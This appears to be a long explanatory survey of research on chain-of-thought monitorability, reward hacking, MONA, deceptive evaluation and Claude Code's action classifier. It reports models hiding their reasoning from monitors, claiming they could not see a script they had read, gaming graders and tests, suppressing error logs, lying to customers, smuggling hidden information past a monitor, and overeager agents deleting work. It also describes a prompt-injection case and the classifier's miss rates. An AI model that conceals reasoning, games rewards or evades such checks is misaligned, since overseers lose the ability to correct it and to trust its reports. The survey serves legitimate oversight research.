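In the terminal environment, Qwen3-8B solved a puzzle and submitted its answer to a checking script. The researchers had randomised the accepted answer, so the only reliable way to succeed was to read the script. They penalised the output either for containing the word "verifier" or for mentioning reading the script's code, as judged by a language model. Under either penalty, the model kept submitting the right answer almost every time, but its reasoning mentioned reading the script less often. Combining both remedies removed the spillover and kept the reward high.

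The 2025 note gives figures for an earlier version of this environment with Qwen3-4B. The judge saw only the model's explanation of each command. With the penalty, the judge's score for mentions of reading the script fell from about 0.32 to 0.13 in the reasoning, and the model solved 11 percentage points fewer tasks. In most attempts, the model read the code and claimed in the same turn that it couldn't see it. Mind and face gave weaker results in these early tests. With the penalty on the phrase "ground truth", the method raised the phrase's frequency in the reasoning in only 5 of 10 runs.

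In the second environment, a 14-billion-parameter model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, with a penalty for writing out the expanded derivative. For (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 2)², the expanded derivative is 4*x*³ + 6*x*² − 6*x* − 4, but the product rule can give the factored form, 2(*x* − 1)(*x* + 2)(2*x* + 1), without that step. The penalty made the expanded form disappear from the reasoning, and the two remedies together brought most of it back at the same training reward.

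This shows that a penalty on answers can change how a model reasons, but it isn't a case of concealment. If the expanded derivative doesn't appear in the reasoning, the model may have used another method. The researchers accept this.

In the third environment, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers were random, but the prompt revealed each one in a hint, such as a professor's remark. A judge penalised answers that mentioned the hint. The model kept using the hint but mentioned it much less in its reasoning. This is real concealment, because the model had no other way to find the answer.

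Here, each remedy alone preserved the monitor's ability to detect use of the hint but lowered the training reward. Together, they kept detection close to what it was without the penalty, but the reward fell almost to zero. A reward near zero could mean that the model answered wrongly, or that it answered correctly but was penalized for mentioning the hint. The paper's abstract describes the remedies as a Pareto improvement (better on one measure and no worse on the other), which was true in two of the three environments.

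### When the task reward is enough

Both remedies keep the first term of the gradient, in which the task reward reinforces the reasoning. That term can cause trouble even when there is no penalty. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models in three environments with flawed task rewards. In one, the grader accepted any negative number as the answer to a hard mathematics problem. In another, the model had to translate theorems into the proof language Lean, and the grader checked only that the result compiled, so a trivial statement passed.

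In these two environments, the task reward alone led to reasoning that looked like an honest attempt, followed by an answer that exploited the flaw. A monitor reading the reasoning became much less accurate. In the third environment, which involved writing short programs, this happened only after the researchers added a reward for satisfying the monitor. A judge model rated the reasoning from all these runs almost perfectly legible, so legibility is a poor sign that reasoning is informative.

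This probably happened because the reasoning no longer affected the answer. A model that will answer "−1" to every problem earns the same reward whatever its reasoning, so nothing in training keeps the reasoning connected to the answer.

But training on results doesn't always have this effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* examines reports that monitorability improves early in reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and finds that any improvement depends strongly on the training data, including its diversity.

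### What a model can afford to leave out

Drori and colleagues' models left out things they didn't need to write down. For example, a model can read an answer from a file and submit it without discussing the plan. When a task is too hard to do without written reasoning, leaving out a step should lower the model's reward, which limits spillover. This limit weakens as models become able to do more without writing.

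OpenAI's November 2026 study of training stages uses *no-CoT capability*, what a model can do without a chain of thought, as one of its two proxies for monitorability. Wang and colleagues found that this capability improves with some changes of architecture and with lower base-model *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before later training. Developers routinely lower perplexity because doing so makes models more capable in general. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and no-CoT capability.

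The other proxy, *chain-of-thought controllability*, is a model's ability to shape its own reasoning on request. OpenAI's March 2026 paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a test with over 13,000 tasks, each of which pairs a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The most capable of the 13 models tested complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Many wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but continued to break it.

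The two OpenAI studies differ on how reinforcement learning affects controllability. The March study found that one 7-billion-parameter model's controllability score fell more than tenfold as it trained on mathematics. In November, Wang and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can both increase controllability. Both findings may be right, since a model trained only on mathematics gets little practice at following instructions, but this is a guess.

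Neither proxy measures concealment. A model with high no-CoT capability could leave its reasoning out, but it doesn't necessarily do so. A model that can't write in lowercase on request might still have learned from training to avoid mentioning a hint, because spillover doesn't require deliberate control. Low controllability is therefore reassuring about models that try to fool their monitors, but it is little evidence of whether training has led a model to disclose less.

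The UK AI Security Institute tracks a wider set of properties when it tests models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

If reasoning can drift away from the answer even when the reward ignores it, a developer might do better to reward the connection between them. Anwar and colleagues score each piece of reasoning by how much it helps to predict the answer that follows. For one prompt *x*, the model writes *n* attempts, each with reasoning *z*<sub>i</sub> and answer *y*<sub>i</sub>. The reward for attempt *i* is

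$$r_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\left[\log\pi(y_i\mid x,z_i) - \log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(y_i\mid x,z_k)\right]$$

where |*y*<sub>i</sub>| is the answer's length. Suppose there are four attempts, and an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning but 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the bracket is ln(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the reasoning is so generic that the answer is equally likely after all four, the bracket is zero.

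Averaged over attempts, the bracket estimates the mutual information between reasoning and answer, given the prompt. For any trait *b* of the answer that a monitor looks for, such as cheating, this splits into two parts:

$$I(y;z\mid x) = I(b;z\mid x) + I(y;z\mid b,x)$$

Only the first part helps the monitor. Reasoning could reveal which variable names a program will use without revealing whether the program cheats. Monitoring therefore requires some mutual information, but having it doesn't guarantee that monitoring will work. The monitor also has to be able to understand the text.

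This method breaks the rule that the reward must never depend on the reasoning. It would fail the audit in which a tester changes only the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes. The argument for an exception is that the reward involves no monitor and no list of bad thoughts, so it doesn't teach the model what to avoid saying.

A later paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), turns this reward into a separate stage after ordinary training. The method concentrates on the least informative reasoning and penalises the model for changing which answers it gives after a given piece of reasoning. The penalty discourages the model from inventing a private code. As in reward targeting, the information reward trains only the reasoning and the penalty trains only the answer. Both still change the same weights, so parametric spillover remains possible.

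One test started with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks while hiding it from a monitor.

| Further training | Attempts that cheat | Correct programs | Cheats flagged | Other attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Information reward, with penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
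| Information reward, no penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

With the full method, the share of attempts containing an unnoticed cheat fell from about 85% to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats. Longer reasoning explains little of the improvement, since the model rewarded for length wrote about as much.

In another test, a customer-support model had learned to deny product defects after training on documents that described a monitor and the threat of a shutdown. The information reward cut its denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of relevant conversations. The monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%.

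The abstract's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability is too generous for a third test, on a model trained to shorten its reasoning. In that test, the best-documented run recovered 56.3% of the loss on the science questions used to evaluate it, 42.4% on a broader set of questions and 23.6% on competition mathematics. Simply rewarding length was competitive with the method.

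A model could also game the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. In the earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model with prompts that described the reward. When the prompt described an evaluator that favours reasoning that makes the answer predictable, the share of reasoning texts with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. The information estimate rose by about a quarter, and a judge found the reasoning slightly less complete. Anwar and colleagues consider the gaming minor, and openly stated attempts at it appeared in only about 1% of cases. But a model that works out how its reward is calculated, without being told, might copy its answer just as often.

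### From small models to large training runs

The gradient shows that conditional spillover will exert some pressure wherever frank reasoning makes a penalised answer more likely, but not how strong that pressure is. The toy environments probably exaggerate it. In a comment on the 2025 note, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the cheat needed little reasoning, that the model had to cheat to earn any task reward, and that the judge's penalty was about as close as possible to scoring the reasoning without reading it. Tomek Korbak, who worked on OpenAI's controllability test, expected spillover to shrink in larger models with more reasoning training.

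lukemarks replied that the researchers had not needed to search hard for the effect. In one run four times as long, the judge's score for the reasoning fell further, to 0.05, while the model solved 87% of tasks, more than the 82.6% average of the shorter runs. That weakens the hope that concealment always costs performance, though it is a single run.

In the hint example, if frank and silent reasoning are equally common, the difference between them accounts for 36% of the variance in reward. The share would be much smaller in a large training run, where most of the variance would come from whether the model solved the problem and many environments would have no penalty related to disclosure. As with accidental exposure, though, the effect could still add up over enough episodes.

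There is little evidence from production-scale training. OpenAI's monitorability scores stayed steady during GPT-5 training, which is mildly reassuring. Google's small comparison run, in which the model kept mentioning its hacks, is also mildly reassuring if the penalty for shortcuts still applied to the answers in that run.

Developers have good reason to look for spillover from penalties on answers into the hidden reasoning, but not yet to assume that it has damaged their models. They could measure it by repeating a stage of training without those penalties and comparing how often each model's reasoning admits to behaviour that its actions confirm. The comparison has to be limited to confirmed behaviour, because a penalty that stops a model from cheating will also make it mention cheating less.

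## Hiding outcomes from the evaluator during training

Instead of guessing on the day, a developer training an agent to clean up code branches could wait a week and base the reward on whether any colleague complains about lost work. But an agent trained this way can also earn reward by making its deletions hard to notice.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse of Prat's remedy for conformist experts, which hid the action and showed the consequence. In their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), an overseer sees each step but not its consequences, and scores the step by how useful it expects the step to be. Nothing that happens later affects that step's reward.

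### Short-sighted training, far-sighted scores

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises its own reward plus all the rewards expected to follow. In state *s*<sub>i</sub>, the situation at step *i*, the best action is

$$a_i = \arg\max_a\; r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big]$$

where *T* is the last step and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops the sum and adds a forecast:

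$$a_i = \arg\max_a\; r^{I}(s_i, a) + r^{A}(s_i, a)$$

Here *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and *r*<sup>A</sup> is the *approval*, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer approves of each step.

Under MONA, later rewards must not train earlier steps, and the approval of an action must not depend on its observed consequences. The approval can come from almost anything else, including written rules, a reward model or a research project.

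MONA targets *multi-step* reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps. In *single-step* reward hacking, one undesired action scores well by itself. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA as a remedy for multi-step deception. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only its immediate situation, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, so it can still gain by winning over the overseer.

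### An agent that writes its own tests

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score depended mainly on the share of tests it passed.

Suppose a thorough set of tests and a trivial set are both valid, and each earns 0.1 points. The agent's code then earns 0.7 points for passing 70% of the thorough tests, or 1 point for passing all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with the total, which is 0.8 points for the thorough tests and 1.1 for the trivial ones, so it favors trivial tests. Under MONA, that step earns 0.1 points with either set, so the agent has no reason to prefer the trivial one.

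The ordinary agent was exploiting this heavily after about 500 training steps. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more measured reward, but the MONA agents did better on good tests that the researchers had held back.

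Both methods used the same scores. Scoring intermediate steps, as process supervision does, was therefore not enough to prevent the hack while training still credited earlier steps with later rewards.

The setup was artificial in that the researchers told Gemini to act as a "bad programmer", because it was already so good at these problems that it had little room to improve. They believe this instruction affected exploration and learning in subtle ways.

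### A loan decision without nationality

In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then read only the rewritten version and accepted or rejected the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

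The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in the original application. The decision step was still using nationality, which reached it through a hidden message in the rewritten text. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference to its score.

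Withholding nationality from the decision step failed under ordinary training because the step that rewrote its input received more reward when its text conveyed nationality. MONA removed that incentive by training the rewriting step only on the monitor's score.

The monitor's penalty may not have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding mentions of nationality, and got qualitatively the same results. They suggest the model already tended not to mention nationality. The comparison with MONA is still valid, because the two methods differed only in whether the rewriting step received the decision's reward.

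In *Optimization around Control*, a talk about these results, Farquhar predicts that companies will find it hard to release agents that their own monitors keep flagging, so they will be strongly tempted to train against the monitors. He proposes splitting the rewards by step to make such training less likely to teach concealment. Reward targeting, a remedy for feedback spillover, also applies different rewards to different pieces of text, but it trains the earlier text on the task reward without the penalty. In the loan task, MONA instead trained the earlier text on the penalty without the task reward.

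### A camera that the agent can block

The third experiment used a simple simulated grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected this. But each box in the hole earned a point, so an agent that first blocked the camera with one box could push in both.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the original team's released data. With ordinary training, a neural network agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never hacked the reward and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

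In another test, Farquhar and colleagues began with an agent that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this behaviour in about as many steps as it took to teach a new agent the intended behaviour. The method can therefore work even when the agent has already discovered the hack.

These results rely on an excellent overseer. The researchers computed the approval from an agent that already did the task perfectly, which a developer wouldn't normally have. Heath replaced this approval with a learned one. The reward was one classifier's estimate of the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, minus another classifier's estimate of the probability that it belonged to hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

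Heath's results are weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because the agent rarely completed the task and so had little opportunity to hack it. The training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. The learned approval also included a classifier trained to recognise hacking, whereas MONA is meant to work when the overseer can't recognise it.

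Farquhar and colleagues also tried an auction in which two agents could earn more by taking turns winning at very low prices. Agents given ordinary training never settled on this strategy, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent. The evidence for MONA therefore comes from three small environments that the researchers designed to produce multi-step hacks.

### The cost in performance

MONA will usually earn less measured reward than successful ordinary training. If the measured reward is accurate, this is simply a loss. In AlphaGo's Go match against Lee Sedol, one of its moves looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who scored each move by how promising it looked would have given it a low score.

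The size of the loss depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval equals the expected value of continuing in the best possible way, MONA finds the best strategy. If the approval equals the expected value of letting an expert finish the task, MONA does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because at every step it chooses the action that would leave the expert in the best position, even if the expert would have chosen a different one.

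Developers can also choose an intermediate setting, in which training counts the actual rewards from the next *M* steps and relies on approval after that. In the camera environment, a longer horizon let the agent succeed with a less accurate overseer, but the hack returned when the horizon was too long. Longer horizons were safe when the hack took more steps to set up. Developers wouldn't know how many steps an unknown hack takes, so they have to choose *M* cautiously.

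In January 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of that time and recommended more monitoring first. They considered MONA most valuable where developers can't trust their measure of results and can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures.

### Approval that depends on results

A developer might try to recover some of the lost performance by basing approval on simulated results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the decision from the rewritten application, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The model in training could no longer coordinate with its own later step, but it learned to influence the frozen model instead, and nationality again affected the decisions.

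They describe a range of ways to produce approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer produces its approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts the result if it finished the task itself | Rejects plans it couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Rejects plans whose value it can't see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Traders may foresee that a hack will earn a high reward, and so raise its approval |
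| Finishes the task itself in a simulator | The agent may nudge it into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Close to ordinary training, except that the agent can't exploit anything the simulator leaves out |
| Waits for the real result | The same as ordinary training |

The main experiments used the second option. The researchers left it to others to measure how safety changes across this range in a realistic setting, and Heath's small study covers only part of the range.

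### Evaluators who see only part of the record

MONA lets the overseer see the model's action but not what happens afterward. If the overseer can't see part of what has already happened, training can teach the model to exploit what the overseer misses.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives an early example, in which people compared short video clips of simulated robots. One robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines that gave the evaluators more information about depth.

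Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a general theory of this problem. Let *h* be the full history of an episode and *G*(*h*) its true *return*, the total reward it deserves. The evaluator sees only a record *O*(*h*), such as a log, and forms a belief *B* about which histories could have produced it. The evaluator's estimate of the return is

$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{h' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(h))}\big[G(h')\big]$$

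Standard training on this evaluator's preferences finds the policy, or way of choosing actions, with the highest average *G*<sub>obs</sub> instead of the highest average *G*. The evaluator's errors in the two directions are

$$E^{+}(h) = \max\big(0,\, G_{\mathrm{obs}}(h) - G(h)\big), \qquad E^{-}(h) = \max\big(0,\, G(h) - G_{\mathrm{obs}}(h)\big)$$

Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it increases both the average overestimate *E*<sup>+</sup> and the average *G*<sub>obs</sub>. It shows *overjustification* if it reduces both the average underestimate *E*<sup>−</sup> and the average true return, which means it gives up performance to look better.

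Lang and colleagues prove that when the record contains no random noise, such training can go wrong only through these two failures. If the policy it favours isn't truly optimal, and no truly optimal policy would have scored as well with the evaluator, the favoured policy must show at least one of them compared with a truly optimal one.

### Hiding an error message

One of their examples is an agent that installs software. It earns 1 point for installing graphics drivers, then can either stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics hardware. Success brings the total to 11, and failure brings it to −4. The agent can also suppress error messages, which lowers the total for a failure to −5 because the user dislikes hidden failures.

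The evaluator sees only the log. If the log shows that the drivers installed successfully and doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent stopped there or it hid a failure. If the evaluator thinks these are equally likely, it values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

The table compares the true and apparent average returns for two cases. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time and the evaluator suspects a hidden failure with 50% probability. In the second, it installs successfully 10% of the time and the evaluator suspects a hidden failure with 90% probability, so the silent log looks worth −4.4 to the evaluator.

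| After installing the drivers | True return, first case | Apparent return, first case | True return, second case | Apparent return, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, report errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, suppress errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the best choice is to try CUDA and report any errors, but training favours suppressing the errors, a behaviour called deceptive inflation. A reported failure looks worth −4 to the evaluator, while a hidden one looks worth −2 but is actually worth −5.

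In the second case, the agent should stop, because the CUDA installation will probably fail. But stopping looks like hiding a failure, so training favours attempting the installation and reporting all errors. The agent gives up 3.5 points of true return to avoid suspicion, which is overjustification.

With these rewards, training stops favouring suppressed errors over reported ones once the evaluator's suspicion exceeds 5/6 (about 83%). More suspicion would therefore solve the problem in the first case, but it leads to the wasteful installation in the second.

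An ideal evaluator that knew exactly how the agent chooses its actions would avoid both failures and could estimate the policy's average return correctly even without a log. Blackwell's theorem assumes this kind of evaluator, but a real one doesn't know how a model chooses its actions while training is still changing it.

### When feedback can reveal the true return

If developers knew what evaluators believe after seeing each record, they could try to correct for it. Lang and colleagues worked out when this is possible. Let the matrix **Γ** convert a reward for each state into a return for each history, and let the matrix **B** convert those returns into the average the evaluator expects after each record. Unlimited feedback then determines the true return, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best, exactly when

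$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma} = \{0\}$$

The left side contains every change to the returns that changing the rewards for states could produce without changing the evaluator's expectations. If the only such change is zero, only one return function fits the feedback.

The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, adding 10 points to a success with suppressed errors and subtracting 10 from one without them would not change any of the feedback. At a 50% success rate, suppressing errors would then be worth 8 points on average and reporting them −1.5. A developer with unlimited feedback and perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs could still train the agent to hide errors.

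In a second example, a package installs without a message unless the agent asks for a detailed log. Here, feedback does determine the true return. The researchers tried correcting for the evaluator's beliefs in four simulated cases, two from each example. This produced the best policy in three cases, but they attribute one of those successes to luck because the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain.

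When the condition holds, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered return. Finding out what real evaluators believe is harder, because their beliefs differ from one another and they don't form a belief about every detail of a complex system.

### Letting evaluators see what happened next

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) improved training by giving evaluators more information about consequences. They studied chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper who rates the conversation immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, uses a language model to simulate the shopper's decision and its outcome, and the evaluator sees the outcome before giving feedback.

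The researchers defined the shopper's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacked a required feature. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When they trained the chatbot on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose but true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two products had it. When they trained it with simulated hindsight, both satisfaction and true utility rose.

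They then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B with 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots about equally at first, so immediate ratings could hardly have distinguished them. The study's outcomes were simple facts, such as whether a television had the required resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for consequences that unfold over many stages.

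### Which influence the training rule removes

Hiding outcomes helped in MONA, while revealing them helped with the shopping chatbots. Both findings can be true because a model can influence its reward in more than one way. It can change later events that the reward measures, or change what the evaluator believes about events that the evaluator can't see.

MONA removes the reward for changing later events. In the CUDA example, an overseer that sees each command before it runs, and knows that installation succeeds half the time, would forecast 3.5 points for reporting errors and 3 for suppressing them. It would approve the command that reports errors, and the agent would gain nothing from a misleading log because the log comes too late to affect the score. If the overseer wrongly thought installation succeeds only 10% of the time, it would tell the agent to stop. This would lose 2.5 points,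 but it wouldn't reward deception.

In Lang and colleagues' theory, the evaluator also lacks information, but training optimises the whole episode, including the steps that determine what the evaluator sees. A hidden outcome is therefore dangerous there and much less so under MONA. MONA would lose this protection if its overseer scored the installation command from its log alone, because the agent could then hack the reward in a single step by suppressing errors.

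Simulated hindsight removes much of the reward for misleading the evaluator, because the evaluator no longer has to guess the outcome. But it rewards the chatbot for influencing the shopper's decision. This is desirable when the outcome measure is accurate, as it was in the shopping study. The loan experiment with the frozen decision model had a similar structure, and its reward taught the model to pass on information that the developers wanted to exclude.

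Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator do little harm, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper. This protects against false claims about a product, but a chatbot might still learn to steer shoppers towards products that the simulator overrates. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep using forecasts for very capable future systems and to deal with single-step hacks by other means. Hindsight seems better for advice whose results are easy to check.

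### What hiding outcomes leaves unprotected

MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, which can be serious. In the programming task, an agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The shopping chatbot trained on immediate feedback learned to make false claims under an evaluator that, much like a MONA overseer, approved conversations without seeing the outcomes. Letting an agent explain its action can improve the overseer's forecast, but it also gives the agent more opportunity to persuade the overseer.

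Each step also has to be small enough that the overseer can evaluate it and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be a severe constraint for agents far more capable than people. Feedback spillover also remains possible within a step.

MONA also removes only the incentive to hack that its own training stage would otherwise create. An agent may have learned a hack in earlier training, or it may stumble on one whose first step earns high approval. The overseer may approve a harmful step because it doesn't foresee the harm.

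A developer could look for such mistakes by showing the outcomes to a separate monitor that doesn't affect the reward. Retraining the overseer on what the monitor finds would probably improve its forecasts. But if some of the apparently good outcomes were successful hacks, the retrained overseer would learn to approve the steps that led to them, and outcomes would again affect the reward.

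## Approving an agent's actions without reading its explanations

MONA's overseer predicts where a step will lead to score it for training. After deployment, an action reviewer makes a similar prediction to decide whether a command may run. Anthropic and Google have both built reviewers that do this without reading the agent's explanation. An earlier proposal had the overseer read almost nothing.

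### An overseer that reads only short messages

In *Universality and security amplification*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers overseers who mean well but can be corrupted by what they read. He defines an *attack* as a series of messages that makes an overseer stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotage. Adding more overseers doesn't help if they all read the same argument.

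Christiano proposes giving each overseer only small questions. A group splits a big question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results, so nobody reads the whole question. Researchers call this *low-bandwidth oversight*. If every possible attack is more complex than any single part, no part can contain one.

To make this precise, Christiano defines the complexity of a question *Q* as

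$$k(Q) = -\log_2 \mu(Q)$$

where μ(*Q*) is the probability that he would produce *Q* if he picked questions at random. Half the time, he imagines picking a random part of a random larger question. "When did it happen?" could be part of asking whether an event caused the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If each question has 16 parts, a part gets at least 1/32 of the combined probability of all the questions it could have come from. The part is therefore simpler than the original question as long as the original accounts for less than 1/32 of that total. In other words, each part has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the original. Christiano was sure that a better definition of complexity existed.

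Limiting what an overseer can read also makes the overseer easier to test. One person writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 a year, and a deliberate search should find attacks much faster than random sampling. Christiano thought a team could check whether 100 million (10<sup>8</sup>) random questions contained an attack. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10<sup>8</sup> questions and "pretty unsafe" with 10<sup>30</sup>, but these were intuitions, not measurements. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10<sup>8</sup> possible two-word messages and more than 10<sup>30</sup> possible eight-word messages.

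The main objection is that some tasks may not split into small parts. Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, gave the example of translation. People who learn a language from examples can translate a sentence they read in full, but they may not be able to explain how or divide the work. Christiano accepted that translations would get worse. After enough splitting, the group might no longer know French and could only recommend a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer" and left open whether enough copies of it could together solve arbitrarily hard problems.

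An overseer that can read only two words could not read the request to clean up old branches or the command that deletes them. Companies have therefore deployed reviewers without such a strict limit on length, but they still try to keep out text that could manipulate the reviewers.

### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that they had stopped reading them. Auto mode, which the company described in March 2026, hands most of the decisions to a language model called the *transcript classifier*. An action can pass through three tiers:

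1. The software allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, along with actions that the user has approved in advance.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

Some users have approved whole categories of actions in advance, such as running any Python program. Auto mode suspends these broad approvals because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

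Before the classifier runs, the software removes the agent's messages and reasoning, the description the agent attaches to each tool call, and the tool results. The user's messages and the bare tool calls remain. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier also receives the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions, but does not receive read-only steps such as searches.

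Anthropic hides the agent's words from the classifier so that the agent can't argue for its own actions. An agent might write that the user "implicitly approved" a deletion, or that a file is definitely its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for overeager agents and honest mistakes, and in both cases the agent may sincerely believe an explanation that is wrong.

Tool results are a different problem because strangers can write them. In a *prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier never reads the file, but it can still block the action because the user never asked the agent to send passwords anywhere. The agent does read the file, so a separate probe scans tool results first and adds a warning to suspicious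 ones.

The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage receives the same input and is instructed to reason carefully before deciding. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the software prompts the user.

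The classifier's instructions also rule out relying on the agent's judgement about what the user has consented to. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. If the user says to wait for a review before deploying, only a later message from the user can lift that restriction, even if the agent concludes that the review has happened.

### What the reviewer catches and misses

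Anthropic published these figures for its own system:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

On the real tool calls, the second stage reduces wrongful blocks from about 850 to about 40, but it also makes the system miss more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 overeager actions, nine of which were missed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

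In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't asked it to overwrite the branch's history. The classifier could read what the user had said, so hiding the agent's explanations probably didn't cause these errors. Showing the explanations might have made them more common, since an overeager agent would tend to argue for a generous reading of the user's words.

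Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, which made it worse on the overeager actions. The company suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to frame its actions favourably. It gave no figures. It also reported the two additions together, so the result doesn't show how much of the decline came from persuasion and how much from length. Experiments on judges swayed by reasoning, and on monitors given excerpts, address the two effects more directly.

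The classifier had the fewest misses when the user's messages were also removed, leaving it only the tool calls. But this version blocked actions that users had plainly requested. A user may have wanted a branch deleted, for example, but the tool call alone doesn't show that. A low false negative rate isn't enough to show better judgement, because a classifier that blocked every action would have no false negatives.

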